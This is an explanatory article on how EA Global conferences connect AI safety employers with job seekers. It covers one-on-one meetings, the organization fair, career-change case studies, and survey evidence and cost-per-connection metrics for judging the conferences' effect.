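# EA Global as a recruitment and networking hub for AI safety

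## How EA Global brings AI safety employers and job seekers together

EA Global is a series of conferences that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, has run since 2015. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out what helps others most and then do it through their careers or donations. Its main causes include global poverty, farmed animals, pandemics and AI safety. Attendees can go to talks, but they spend much of the weekend in one-on-ones, short private meetings that they mostly arrange themselves. AI safety organizations look for staff in these meetings, and people who want to enter the field look for advice, introductions and jobs.

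AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The work includes technical research on models, policy and legal analysis, and a good deal of operations and training. Many of the employers are nonprofits little known outside the field. The job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, recently listed 15 openings at the research centre Constellation, 17 at the research group FAR AI, and 6 at GovAI, which helps decision-makers prepare for advanced AI. Beginners often need training first, which programmes such as MATS offer. MATS gives participants a research mentor and introduces them to AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California. Its winter 2027 round pays a stipend of about $19,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *MATS Research*.

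The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports three kinds of event, which suit recruiters to different degrees. EA Global is for people who already understand the movement's ideas and act on them, many of whom work in related jobs or are choosing between such jobs. Local organizers run the EAGx conferences, with money and software from CEA, for a broader and more regional audience that includes people still exploring the ideas. EA Summits last one day and draw mostly newcomers. CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* compares EA Global to TED and EAGx to TEDx.

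### History and size

The first EA Globals took place in California, Oxford and Melbourne within one month in 2015. In *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), CEA staff recall how small the operation was in its early years. The pandemic moved every 2020 event online. The October 2021 event in London was hybrid, with about 900 people attending in person and 630 online. By August 2025, CEA had run 24 EA Globals, and those since 2018 had drawn over 18,000 attendees.

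Applications to EA Global fell in both 2023 and 2024, but attendance then recovered. In *CEA is growing again*, Li (2026) counted 2,294 different people at EA Globals in 2024 and 2,943 in 2025. Total attendance at the three 2024 conferences was 2,870, including several hundred repeat visits. The London conference in June 2025 was the largest up to then, with 1,596 people.

In 2026, EA Global took place in San Francisco in February, London in May and New York in October. CEA expected more than 1,000 people in San Francisco. *David Solar's Quick takes* reported more applications for London than the year before and predicted another record. EA Global is scheduled to return to San Francisco in March 2027 and London in May 2027.

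### From application to follow-up

A software engineer who wants to move into AI safety can apply to every EA Global in a given year with one form, as CEA explains in *EA Global 2026*. The form has three brief questions, according to people who replied in astonishment to an applicant who had spent three hours on it.

One member of the admissions team reads each application, and one or two more read it if the case is borderline. They may look the applicant up on LinkedIn or write to a reference. According to *EA Global admissions bar*, they mainly consider how well the applicant understands EA ideas and whether the applicant is in a position to advance in useful work or help others do so. Since 2024 they have given less weight to understanding of EA ideas for people with long professional experience. CEA's examples of applications that might fail include one that states "I plan to start an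 AI safety organisation" without any detail or relevant background. CEA approved 84% of 3,460 applications in 2024, and the dispute about admissions concerns the selection criteria more than the rejection rate. A ticket costs $500 by default, but students and people looking for work can ask for a free one.

Attendees get access to Swapcard, the event app, one to two weeks before the conference. Each attendee writes a profile with their current work, topics they want to discuss, expertise they can offer and contact details. The app also has the agenda, a map and a jobs board, but attendees mainly use it to request meetings. They choose a person, a free time and a meeting point, then send a request with a message, which the other person must accept.

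Newcomers tend to underrate booking one-on-ones before the event. EA Global's (2022) attendee guide for San Francisco urged people to do this and warned that first-timers are often surprised by how much of the event is networking. They commonly regretted not scheduling more meetings beforehand. Local groups now help people prepare. Before EA Global London 2026, EA Switzerland's *Office Hours* (2026) offered a video call on what attendees should do that week about their profiles, schedules and one-on-ones.

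Finding the right people among 1,500 attendees takes some work. Regulars find Swapcard's search function clumsy and prefer a spreadsheet of all attendees, which they can filter by cause, expertise or keyword. CEA introduced one at San Francisco in 2022 and updated it about once a day. *Consider keeping a running list of people you'd like to meet* recommends starting months earlier, noting names whenever someone writes an interesting post or a friend mentions a promising project, then checking who is coming once Swapcard opens. Before London 2025, attendees could also introduce themselves publicly in the *EAG London '25 Coordination Thread* (2025) and mark on a slider whether they came mainly as a mentor or as a mentee.

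The profile matters because employers and job seekers look for each other. One attendee who reads the entire list before each conference complained that some profiles state only a wish to get into alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which gives no reason to get in touch. A paper title, a link or even an idea that fascinates the person would be enough. Frances Lorenz, who later joined CEA's events team, attended her first conference at London 2021. Sawyer Bernath, then head of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on catastrophic risks, contacted her to offer advice simply because he had seen that she was trying to build up the AI safety community.

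In *How to best prepare to EAG*, an experienced attendee recommends booking early with recruiters and with mid-career or senior professionals, who have jobs and mentorship to offer. CEA confirms that senior professionals are the most sought-after people at the event, so their calendars fill quickly. Not everyone opens the conference app on its first day, so some regulars send one batch of requests early and another just before the conference. They also prefer the app's "meet" button to its "connect" button, because people readily accept a connection and then forget it, while an accepted meeting goes straight into both calendars.

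Attendees have had trouble scheduling meetings. *Get organised for EAG use Google Calendar for meetings* describes hearing from many attendees who had missed at least one meeting through double bookings or confusion about the schedule. Some newcomers ended up with too few meetings because they had counted on requests that nobody confirmed. *Ivan Burduk's Quick takes* notes that attendees had asked for rescheduling and a link to outside calendars since CEA began using the app. The calendar link now exists.

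The conference follows a standard pattern. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* page for London 2025 lists a reception on Friday, full days on Saturday and Sunday, and an end to the programme at about six on Sunday evening. One-on-one meetings take place throughout. Judging by attendees' descriptions, they typically last about half an hour and are held at tables, in tents or on walks around the venue. Some people book few and listen to talks instead, while others have meetings all weekend. The attendee who gave the calendar advice had about ten a day for three days. With that many meetings, it is hard to remember what one wanted from each person, so regulars keep a list of points for each meeting. They also leave a break after every four or so and keep a few slots free for people they discover late.

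The engineer should come away with notes and an email address, because hardly anyone looks at Swapcard after the conference. The experienced attendee who advised booking recruiters early admits to not remembering meetings afterwards and leaves the follow-up to the other person, unless the attendee was the one asking for help. So a good conversation with a busy researcher may lead to nothing unless the job seeker writes first. Few people do, according to one regular, so a short message with the promised link or document stands out.

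### The organization fair and office hours

A one-on-one meeting takes an employer half an hour per candidate, and someone has to choose the candidates in advance from profiles of a few lines. This works well for filling a narrowly defined role, but badly for an organization that wants many applicants or that most attendees have never heard of and so would not think to contact.

The organization fair, the conference's career fair, fills some of this gap. Employers staff stands where anyone can ask questions, and regular attendees use the fair to speak to organizations they couldn't book a meeting with. Attendance figures for the in-person fairs are scarce, but the fair was the most-attended event of the 2024 online conference, EAGxVirtual, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2025). It may matter less in person, where attendees have more chance encounters.

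During office hours, a speaker or a member of an organization's staff is available at a set time, and people come without an appointment. The host can answer a common question, such as what a fellowship expects of applicants, once for several people. In *EAGxVirtual speaker announcements, timings and other updates*, the organizers used a single form for groups that wanted to staff the career fair or host office hours. *EA Connect 2025* (2025) advertised office hours with speakers, a career fair and 15-minute calls with mentors at CEA's December 2025 online event. One contributor to the *EA Global and EAGx megathread* held "unofficial office hours" at an EAGx in Berlin, with a name on a sheet of paper and a fixed place to sit. In the same thread, an organizer described areas marked "no 1-1 meetings", where people could join a group conversation. At an EAGx in Rotterdam, the sofas in such an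 area, next to the food, were almost always full.

MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group that studies the economics and governance of AI among other things, sent eight people to EA Global in London in May 2026. They met staff of Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, the UK government's AI safety institute, the think tank Rethink Priorities and the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy. Job seekers would want to reach the same people, though these meetings did not amount to hiring.

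Some recruiting happens outside the venue. MATS lists an "AI Safety x EAG Mixer" in Berkeley, an evening of drinks and conversation for people already in the field, with 434 attendees. For comparison, the February 2024 Bay Area conference had 820.

### How many meetings, and how few talks

Attendees at London 2021 reported about 12 one-on-ones each, and the number seems to have held as the conference grew. In *A reflection on EA Global London*, Harling (2025), who ran the London 2025 programme, thought it likely that more than 10,000 meetings took place there. Each meeting involves two people, so 10,000 meetings among 1,596 attendees come to about 12.5 per person.

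CEA's own statistic is lower, probably because it counts each meeting once rather than once for each participant. In *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024), CEA reported 6.73 Swapcard meetings per person, against an average of 5.24 at the three conferences of 2023. It did not specify how it counted meetings, but dividing meetings by attendees in the London 2025 estimate gives a similar figure, 6.3. If each meeting counts once, a typical attendee sat in twice the published number, or about 13.5 meetings in the Bay Area and 10.5 at the 2023 conferences.

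The app doesn't record many one-on-ones because they start without a booking, at lunch, at a meetup or on the way out of a workshop. An average also doesn't show the difference between a senior researcher with a full calendar and a student with four accepted meeting requests.

CEA limited the 2024 Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, including AI. Some attendees liked having so many relevant people in one place, while others found the event too focused on AI. The higher number of meetings may be because people book more when more of the other attendees are relevant to them, but the conference was also smaller than most, and one event isn't enough to confirm that explanation.

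CEA has also shifted its budget from talks toward meetings. Each attendee cost CEA about $2,000 in 2023, before ticket income, and the events team wanted to reduce that figure. For Boston in 2024, it removed one stage to test whether the conference could offer fewer talks and remain as valuable, and it spent about $55,000 less on audiovisual services than the year before. Only a couple of people said in the feedback survey that there were too few talks and workshops. This is weak evidence by itself, because people who care mostly about talks can watch many of them on YouTube and may never have applied. But it is consistent with CEA's advice to attendees in San Francisco two years earlier that one-on-ones are often a better use of their time and that they should not feel pressure to attend many sessions.

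Using a single main stage was a minor saving. CEA cut more than $260,000 from food and drink at the same conference, partly by dropping dinner on Saturday and Sunday. That was arguably the riskier cut for a networking event, because many unplanned meetings begin over meals. The team was satisfied enough with the single-stage test to make it the default for the 2025 US conferences, while leaving open the option of more stages in London.

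## The case that meetings at EA Global lead to AI safety jobs

Supporters of EA Global argue that AI safety is a small field that hires partly through referrals, so the quickest way in is to meet the people who make them. A newcomer searching alone may need months to learn which organizations exist, what staff they need and whether they would consider someone with the newcomer's background. At the conference, the newcomer can ask a dozen employers, mentors and funders these questions in one weekend. Employers also meet capable people whom their own contacts would not have mentioned.

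The claim about referrals is best supported for jobs outside research. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, describes a shortage of program managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff and founders in *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, its announcement for an online panel. Research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, it says, while other openings often attract only a few. Yet people get these non-research jobs mainly through referrals and familiarity with the field, which leaves outsiders without a clear route in.

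Ben West, who hires for AI safety jobs, wrote in the comments on Marais's *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) about having trouble advertising for highly skilled people. West said the word "senior" discourages talented young applicants, while "highly skilled" mostly tests how confident people are. Asking trusted acquaintances for names works well, but it means hiring nobody from outside that circle. Another commenter objected that if every employer does this, the same people move between the same organizations. A conference lets employers meet people outside their circle and still judge them in person.

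A job can attract many applicants even when few are qualified. One career changer learned from rejection emails that 372 people had applied for a single operations manager job, 170 for an operations lead and 130 for a chief of staff. With that many applicants, it plausibly helps if someone on the staff remembers a good conversation with one of them. But the conversation doesn't create another job, so if it moves one good candidate ahead of another, the applicant gains much more than the field does. The field gains most when the employer would otherwise have hired someone clearly weaker or left the job unfilled.

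### From a conversation to a job

CEA's events team surveys attendees three to four months after each conference and publishes some of their stories anonymously. Only 5–10% of attendees respond, so the stories illustrate how a meeting can lead to a job but not how often it does.

At the 2024 Bay Area conference, one attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, learned about the programme, applied and became a research fellow there. The attendee mainly gained information from the meeting, so its value depends on whether they would otherwise have soon seen the fellowship advertised elsewhere. Someone at EAGxAustin the same year heard about a chance to co-found an AI governance project and applied. They thought it very unlikely that they would have heard of it otherwise, which makes their account better evidence for the conference's effect, even though it ends with an application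 rather than a job.

Conversations can also persuade people to apply for jobs they could have found on their own. Another attendee in the Bay Area talked to staff at several AI safety organizations, applied for several open positions as a result, and eventually received an offer to become chief operating officer of a small organization that helps bring people into AI safety. Employers also recruit at the conference. At London 2024, someone assembling a team for an AI governance event found another team member and invited someone else to apply for an open position.

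Funding and encouragement can matter before someone is ready for a job. The recorded case is an EAGxSingapore attendee who later entered MATS, then called SERI MATS. A place in such a programme often comes shortly before a permanent job. In its call for applications to its ninth round, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them are at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the UK government's AI safety institute. Ten percent of all alumni from those years had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. MATS selects people who already look promising, so some of them would have found such work without it.

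Longer career changes are harder to credit to any one event. Cameron Holmes spent over a decade building software products in finance and started as a research manager at MATS in London in January 2025, after 18 months of looking. He found contacts and support at EA Global in London in 2024 and in the Bay Area in 2025, but only the London conference can have helped him get the job, because the Bay Area one took place in late February, after he had started. Holmes had also taken BlueDot's alignment course, completed a technical project, received advice from 80,000 Hours and joined meetups of EA tech workers in London. Earlier he had applied for ten positions without getting an interview. His experience of running an internship programme at his old company probably helped too, since the MATS job is largely guiding early-career researchers.

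An urban planning consultant who decided to change careers in 2023, at 57, has given a much more detailed account. A career adviser told him to attend EA Global in London in 2024, which he says he would not have done otherwise. There he went to a dinner hosted by Catalyze Impact, which runs a programme for people who want to found AI safety organizations. He was reluctant to apply because he wanted to find a job, not create one, but he did so when his search dragged on. The programme accepted about 10% of roughly 250 applicants.

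There he met researchers from Cadenza Labs, which works on detecting dishonesty in language models, and he became their part-time volunteer chief operating officer for six months. They met in person at the Bay Area conference in February 2025, then spent the next week working together at two venues that MATS also uses. Before his interview for operations director at MATS, he asked nine of his new contacts for advice. Through them he reached three people with connections to MATS, one of whom was applying for the same job. All three of his references from the career change came from people he had met during it. Two were from the Catalyze programme and one was from CEA, which had hired him to draw up a budget after he met its chief executive at a conference and applied for another job there. He started at MATS in June 2025.

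This is probably the best individual case for EA Global, because the account gives the intermediate steps, several of which began at a conference. He also observed that his core skills had barely changed during the search, but that he had gained knowledge of the field and references from people whom MATS knew or had heard of. BlueDot says these are the two things outsiders lack.

In the same account, getting the job took much more than meetings. The planner applied for 51 jobs between the start of 2024 and April 2025 and counted 50 rejections. He learned about most openings from the 80,000 Hours job board. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on the career change, about 18% of them on EA conferences and 136 one-on-ones. He could afford to work part-time, travel and volunteer, and he doubts that this combination of activities was essential.

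Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating paid work as a side project while she volunteered for two AI safety organizations. At EA Global in London in 2026, people told her that the field needed her skills and that she should make herself more visible and show that she shared its concerns. By early June, about a week after the conference, she had some promising leads but no paid contract. It was too soon to call this a failure, but her case shows that someone can get encouragement and still be far from having a job. Another career changer replied to her that the field may be selecting for people who can afford a long period of uncertainty.

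### Research and policy contacts

A conference can lead to collaboration faster than to a job, because collaboration doesn't need a vacancy. At the 2024 Bay Area conference, an assistant professor of law met a state legislator, and the two began working on a bill about liability for harm caused by AI. The professor also met someone from an AI policy think tank in Washington and later joined its board. In London that year, a member of an EU think tank's AI policy team got comments on the team's plans for a consultation on the EU's AI Act from staff of AI companies, other think tanks and two organizations that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research. AI safety organizers who met at EAGxAustin held a larger meeting later in the year.

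Research groups attend for similar reasons. MIT FutureTech spoke to the World Bank at London 2026, as well as the AI organizations it met there, and reported much interest in its work from people in AI economics and governance. It did not name a joint project that followed. Feedback and interest are weaker outcomes than a bill or a board seat.

*Supporting online connections*, an analysis of whether the movement's online forum could bring more people together, roughly estimates that 1–5% of the connections people make at EA Globals lead to a concrete outcome such as a hire or a joint paper. If each attendee makes about nine connections, as CEA's figures for 2024 imply, there would be one such outcome for every two to eleven attendees. Even the low end would be impressive for a weekend. But the percentage is a guess, and it covers every cause and kind of collaboration, so the number of AI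 safety jobs would be much smaller.

### MIRI, Redwood Research, MATS and Anthropic

Attendees' stories are mostly anonymous and seldom name the employer. The other source is what well-known AI safety organizations have published about their recruiting. An organization may attend EA Global without recruiting there, or recruit there without hiring anyone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe, was involved from the first conferences in 2015. In a newsletter item in *Grants and fundraisers*, MIRI told readers to apply by 10 June and advertised Elon Musk as the keynote speaker. Nate Soares, MIRI's new head, appeared on a panel about AI with Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), published hours before the Oxford conference, MIRI explained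 why an AI research group belonged at the same event as a charity that gives cash to poor households, but did not mention job openings.

MIRI expanded its research team that summer, and the new researchers had come by other routes. According to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), Jessica Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months before joining on 1 August. Mihály Bárász had attended its earliest workshops, and Scott Garrabrant had stood out at its summer fellows programme. Andrew Critch had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which later ran workshops jointly with MIRI. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credited the hiring of Bárász and Garrabrant to a successful fundraiser and the summer workshops. Soares had received a job offer soon after attending a MIRI workshop in 2013.

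MIRI still relied on workshops in 2019. It held them for computer scientists, paid people to study machine learning for three months, and sent a researcher to visit EA groups and readers of a popular blog along the US East Coast. Workshops make sense for filling research jobs because researchers can watch a candidate think about technical problems for days, while a one-on-one lasts half an hour. EA Global could still have led people to the workshops, but MIRI's 2015 announcements give no example of that.

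There is less public evidence about the other three. *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021) advertised jobs at Redwood, a nonprofit that does applied research on AI alignment, to readers of the forum LessWrong. It also described Constellation, a shared office that Redwood had set up to help people in the field exchange knowledge. Redwood may also have recruited at conferences, but the advert doesn't show whether it did.

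MATS has the closest documented ties to EA Global, since both Holmes and the former urban planner attended the conference before joining its staff. Neither describes a MATS recruiter approaching him there. The planner's account supports a less direct link, that he met people there who later helped him apply. The documented link to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, is even less direct. The conference might lead someone to MATS, and some MATS alumni work at Anthropic, but this does not show that Anthropic recruits at the conference.

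The shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence against the claim that meetings at EA Global lead to AI safety jobs. Employers rarely publish how they first met a new hire, and they may not know which event prompted an application that arrived months later.

### Surveys from outside CEA's events team

Surveys of people already in the field avoid some of these gaps because they cover all influences, not just one event. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, ran a detailed one between September and November 2020. It focused on longtermist work, which aims mainly to protect the long-term future and includes AI safety, preventing engineered pandemics and building the EA community. Advisers in these fields recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, especially those whose promise had become clear since 2017. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 responded.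 It paid each respondent $200, or donated that amount to charity, for a questionnaire that took around three hours.

Survey respondents first listed anything since their teenage years that had increased the good they expected to do, then picked the four most important items. Later they rated 34 specific influences, including CEA. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 point if it had slightly helped a respondent, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, with matching negative points for harm.

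Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents put CEA among their top four factors, but answers varied so much that it still ranked third among the people, organizations and written works they named. It was also one of a small group of influences that ranked high on most measures. Most of CEA's points came from EA Global and EAGx, which together accounted for less than a tenth of all points, since no influence got more than 10%.

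That share may understate the conferences' influence. In the answers about the most important factors, about 30% of the credit went to interactions with specific people and 40% to organizations. A respondent who met a future mentor at EA Global could easily have named the mentor instead of the event.

Other features of the survey favour the conferences or make the result less useful today. Rose warned in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the respondents were mostly success stories, so the survey provides little information about people who tried to enter the field and gave up. Most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018, before MATS existed. Some advisers who chose respondents worked at organizations on the list, and Open Philanthropy funded some of those organizations. Answers also depended on the question. In a sample of 50, about a fifth did not pick an organization or work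 they had earlier called a top factor and chose another from the list instead.

A 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users also suggests that EA Global's influence is common but rarely decisive. When asked about CEA's programmes, 44% said EA Global had influenced their career plans, compared with 64% for the EA Forum. When asked what had influenced them most, 61% chose 80,000 Hours, which is unsurprising among its users, and 7% chose CEA.

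The 2024 EA Survey reached far more people and was much less selective, since anyone could take it. Rethink Priorities' *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* encouraged readers to share the link. Roughly 1,850 people answered the questions about causes, according to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. The survey covers the whole movement, and its published results on EA Global do not separate out people in AI safety.

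Respondents were asked what had most improved their ability to have an impact in the previous 12 months, and they could choose several answers. They were also asked where they had made a valuable new personal connection in the last year.

| Answer | Improved ability to have an impact | Source of a valuable new connection |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global or EAGx | 22.9% | 31.6% |
| Personal contact or connection | 42.3% | 30.8% |
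| 80,000 Hours, all services | 34.1% | not among the leading answers |
| Local EA groups | 18.2% | 28.2% |

The conferences were the top source of new connections, even though many respondents had probably not attended one that year. EA Global alone accounted for 20.1%. This is good evidence that the event succeeds in connecting people, but it doesn't show how many of those connections led to work. EA Global's figure was down from 26.2% in 2022. Most other sources also fell, and the share of people who chose none of the listed sources rose from 19% to 30.6%, so the decline may have little to do with the conference itself.

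The results give less support to the claim that EA Global especially helps newcomers. Among highly engaged respondents, 33.9% had made a valuable connection there, compared with 1.7% of the less engaged. Part of that gap is circular, because the survey lists attending an EA Global as an example of considerable engagement, and CEA admits mainly people who already know the movement's ideas. But recent joiners also named EA Global less often than longer-standing members did, both as a source of connections and as something that improved their ability to have an impact. They were more likely to credit the 80,000 Hours website, its career advice and online courses. Someone new to AI safety may therefore get more from EA Global after some months of study, when they know whom to ask and what to ask for.

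## Whether counting connections and career changes shows that the conference works

CEA judges its conferences largely by how many connections attendees make. A connection is someone an attendee now feels comfortable asking for a favour, such as comments on a draft blog post. This can be someone new or someone the attendee already knew but would not have asked before. CEA (2021) said it focuses on connections because earlier surveys, including Open Philanthropy's, suggested that making connections was the main way its events did good. Connections are also much easier to count than jobs, which may come a year or more after the conference.

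### From survey answers to 155,000 connections

CEA asks attendees how many new connections they made and multiplies the average by the number of attendees. At London 2021, the roughly 900 in-person attendees reported an average of 10.24 connections each, and the 630 online attendees reported 2.41. That makes roughly 9,200 connections in person and 1,500 online, or 10,700 in total.

This method counts each side of a relationship separately. If a student and a research manager would each ask the other for a favour, they add two connections to the total. If only the student would ask, because the manager has forgotten their conversation, they add one.

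The three EA Globals of 2024 produced about 27,000 connections from 2,870 attendances, or a little over nine each. The total since 2018 is more than 155,000, according to *10 Years of EA Global*. CEA now also asks about impactful connections, which are people who might speed up the attendee's path to useful work, for example by leading to a job or a collaboration. Attendees reported about 11,500 of these in 2024, or four each. An attendee can count someone as an impactful connection before anything has come of it.

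After ticket income, each attendee cost CEA about $1,300 in 2024. CEA did not calculate a cost per connection, but dividing by the number of connections gives about $140 for each connection and $325 for each impactful one. The true cost is probably higher. *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) left out staff salaries, software and office space, which would have added about 25% to the costs it reported. If the 2024 figure also leaves them out, the estimates rise to roughly $180 and $425. None of these estimates include the value of the weekend each attendee gives up.

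Whether $140 is cheap depends on how many connections lead to a concrete outcome, such as a hire or a joint paper. If the rough guess of 1–5% mentioned earlier is right, CEA pays about $2,800 to $14,000 per outcome. That would be a good price for an important AI safety hire, but not for a paper that the same people would have written anyway.

The cost per connection can fall without the meetings improving. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (Herbert, 2026) reported ten connections per attendee, which matched both the organizers' target and the result at the previous year's Dutch conference. The cost per attendee had fallen from €586 to €387, so each connection cost a third less. EA Global has become cheaper too. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports a net cost of about $850 per attendee at London 2025.

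### The objection that CEA counts quantity

CEA doubled the in-person size of London 2021 at short notice and estimated that this added about 3,900 connections. In the comments on CEA's report, a regular attendee objected that the count measured quantity, when what matters is whether connections produce results.

The attendee imagined a conference of juniors, who are looking for opportunities, and seniors, who have opportunities to offer. Doubling the number of juniors would produce many more connections between juniors and perhaps fewer between seniors. The effect on matches between the two groups is unclear. Seniors might find better candidates in a larger crowd, or they might have to talk to more people to find a good one. A separate event for seniors would help them meet each other, but juniors would meet fewer of them.

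The same attendee had found the average participant noticeably less promising than in previous years, but admitted that becoming more senior might have affected this impression. The attendee also suspected that connections made at such events tend to be "a bit fake", and suggested asking a random sample of people to contact their connections and see who replied.

Another commenter replied that extra juniors do no harm if they are as able as the existing ones, and that the benefit to 500 additional people could outweigh a slightly worse conference for the first 500. This is a fair point about the conference's total value, but it is less reassuring about AI safety hiring, which is limited by the time of people with jobs or mentorship to offer. If their calendars are already full, admitting more students changes which students they meet without increasing the number.

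CEA's events team largely agreed with the criticism. It called the number of connections one decent, measurable proxy among several and said it was looking for a way to count the connections that cause something good to happen. It replied to the concern about dilution that about 80% of attendees in 2021 had made an important professional connection, such as a potential employer, funder or collaborator. The share had been about the same at earlier conferences.

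This is some evidence that most attendees still made a useful contact after the conference grew. But attendees could choose that answer if they made just one contact, so a researcher who had one good meeting instead of four would look the same in the data. The contact also only had to be a potential employer or collaborator.

### The 2023 study of EAGx conferences and retreats

In July 2023 Ollie Rodriguez, who led CEA's programme for community events, published a study of what attendees had gained from events several months after attending. It compared EAGx conferences with retreats and did not cover EA Global. Rodriguez cautioned that the results do not apply to CEA's other programmes, which often have different aims. EA Global attendees, who tend to be closer to taking a relevant job, may get more jobs per person, but they may also be more likely to get those jobs without a conference.

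Rodriguez surveyed attendees in February and March 2023 about events held three to eight months earlier. About 500 people responded, roughly 90% of them from EAGx. The study compared five EAGx conferences (3,568 attendees) with seven retreats (129 attendees). Most of the retreats were for people who build the EA community.

Besides counting connections, Rodriguez read every written answer about what the attendee had gained and gave it "impact points":

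- 50 points for starting a project in one of the movement's cause areas, meaning roughly full-time work for at least two people for several months
- 20 for an internship, job or full-time grant at an organization aligned with the movement
- 10 for shifting focus to one of its cause areas
- 5 for meeting a collaborator for a later project
- 1 for meeting someone who inspired the attendee to take an opportunity or cause more seriously

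Rodriguez then reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. A job that someone had a 50% chance of getting anyway would be worth about 10 points instead of 20. Rodriguez also applied a discount for the chance that the event would have happened without CEA's support. Based on organizers' answers, Rodriguez estimated that this applied to about 16% of the value of the EAGx conferences and 35% of the value of the retreats.

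| | EAGx conferences | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $880 | $1,573 |
| Connections per person | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Impactful connections per person | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost per connection, after discount | $152 | $310 |
| Cost per impactful connection, after discount | $378 | $797 |
| Cost per impact point, after discounts | $1,219 | $1,711 |

The conferences did better mainly because they cost about half as much per person. Rodriguez was about 75% confident that they were more cost-effective. At $1,219 per point, the 20 points for a job correspond to about $24,000. This gives an idea of the scale, but it is not the cost of an actual hire, since smaller outcomes also earned points.

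The top three stories made up 20–55% of each event's scored value. The EAGxSingapore attendee who later entered MATS was among the high scorers. Someone scored only 1 to 5 points for meeting AI safety researchers who helped them enter the field and explore research agendas. People who had just learned about relevant resources and programmes scored nothing, although some may have later applied.

The scale partly caused this pattern, as Rodriguez acknowledged, because it gave a project 50 times as much credit as inspiration. One commenter would have preferred 50 inspired attendees to one new project. When another commenter asked for a test, Rodriguez capped every score at 5. This changed only 18 responses, all from EAGx attendees, but it raised the conferences' cost per point to $1,639, nearly eliminating their advantage over the retreats, which cost $1,724 per point. About a quarter of the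 conferences' scored value had depended on those 18 responses. Rodriguez still thought that jobs and new teams deserved substantial weight because the events are meant to produce them.

The average number of connections per person is a seriously flawed measure of an event that aims to fill jobs, because two conferences can have the same average even if one leads to three good hires and the other to none. Counting only impactful connections doesn't seem to solve this. Attendees described about 42% of their connections as impactful at the EAGx conferences, 43% at the retreats and 43% at the 2024 EA Globals. These very different events may produce the same mix of connections, but people may also call about two in five of their new contacts impactful wherever they go.

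Rodriguez trusted the basic count most, because attendees gave about the same number months later as they had at the end of the event. That is evidence that connections last after the excitement is over, but it is not conclusive, since people who had kept in touch may have been more willing to answer. One commenter who had attended about five EA Global or EAGx events wrote that, six months later, they would ask practically nobody from those events for a favour.

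The count also omits what people learn. In *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?*, Rodriguez (2023) grouped the answers from the same survey and found that attendees mentioned learning more often than connections, even though the survey had specifically asked about connections. Learning included hearing about new career options and causes. Someone who discovers an AI safety fellowship in a talk and later joins it may gain more than someone who makes ten new contacts. Rodriguez still thought organizers should probably focus on connections, because people can find career information online but have few other ways to meet in person.

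### A comparison with people who stayed at home

All these figures depend on attendees' own judgments of what an event did for them. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), in *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, avoided asking for such judgments. The two, who were both on the organizing committee of EAGxAustralia 2023, asked attendees and non-attendees about their recent behaviour and current attitudes before the conference and again about six months later, then compared the changes in each group. Thirty-eight attendees and 40 non-attendees completed both surveys.

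One question asked how many people in the movement respondents knew well enough to ask a favour, which is very close to CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees began with an average of 12.9. EAGx attendees typically report seven to nine new connections, so the average should have risen by more than half if those connections had lasted and nothing else had changed. Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant difference between the two groups' changes on this question or on applying for jobs at EA organizations. The only significant difference was in donations, and they attributed it largely to the time of year when people give.

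The study was small, and attendees differed from the comparison group from the start. According to a calculation in the comments, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting effects as small as those observed on the attitude and behaviour questions. A reliable test would need around 200 people in each group. Regular attendees might also lose touch with about as many people in a year as they meet at a conference, so attending would keep their network the same size.

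CEA's events team replied that it mainly wants concrete changes of plan, such as new jobs and collaborations, and that much of the value probably comes from a few cases. A study of this size could easily miss those cases, because even if one attendee in ten had changed career because of the conference, the sample would have contained only about four such people. Still, the result should lower confidence that the connections a typical attendee reports lastingly expand their network.

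Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested that larger conferences could run a better test by choosing about sixty borderline applicants, admitting half at random and following up with everyone. EA Global might have enough applicants for this, since CEA did not approve about 550 applications in 2024. The test would show what the conference does for borderline applicants, who may benefit more or less than the strongest candidates.

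### Who answers the surveys

CEA warned in 2021 that its connection totals are probably too high, because more active attendees are more likely both to make connections and to complete the survey. At London 2021, 74% of in-person attendees responded, some after CEA had offered them free books. Those who answered early did not report more connections than those who needed encouragement, so the bias may have been small. Even if everyone who did not respond had made no connections, the in-person total would still have been about 6,800 instead of 9,200.

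Later figures are less reliable. CEA based London 2025's satisfaction score on 523 responses, from about a third of attendees. The follow-up surveys had a response rate of 5–10%, so scaling up the reported jobs and collaborations would overstate the total by a factor of 10 to 20 if nobody else had found a job or collaboration. That extreme is unlikely, but people who have just been hired have an obvious reason to reply. In the 2023 study, Rodriguez extrapolated from about one in eight EAGx attendees to all of them.

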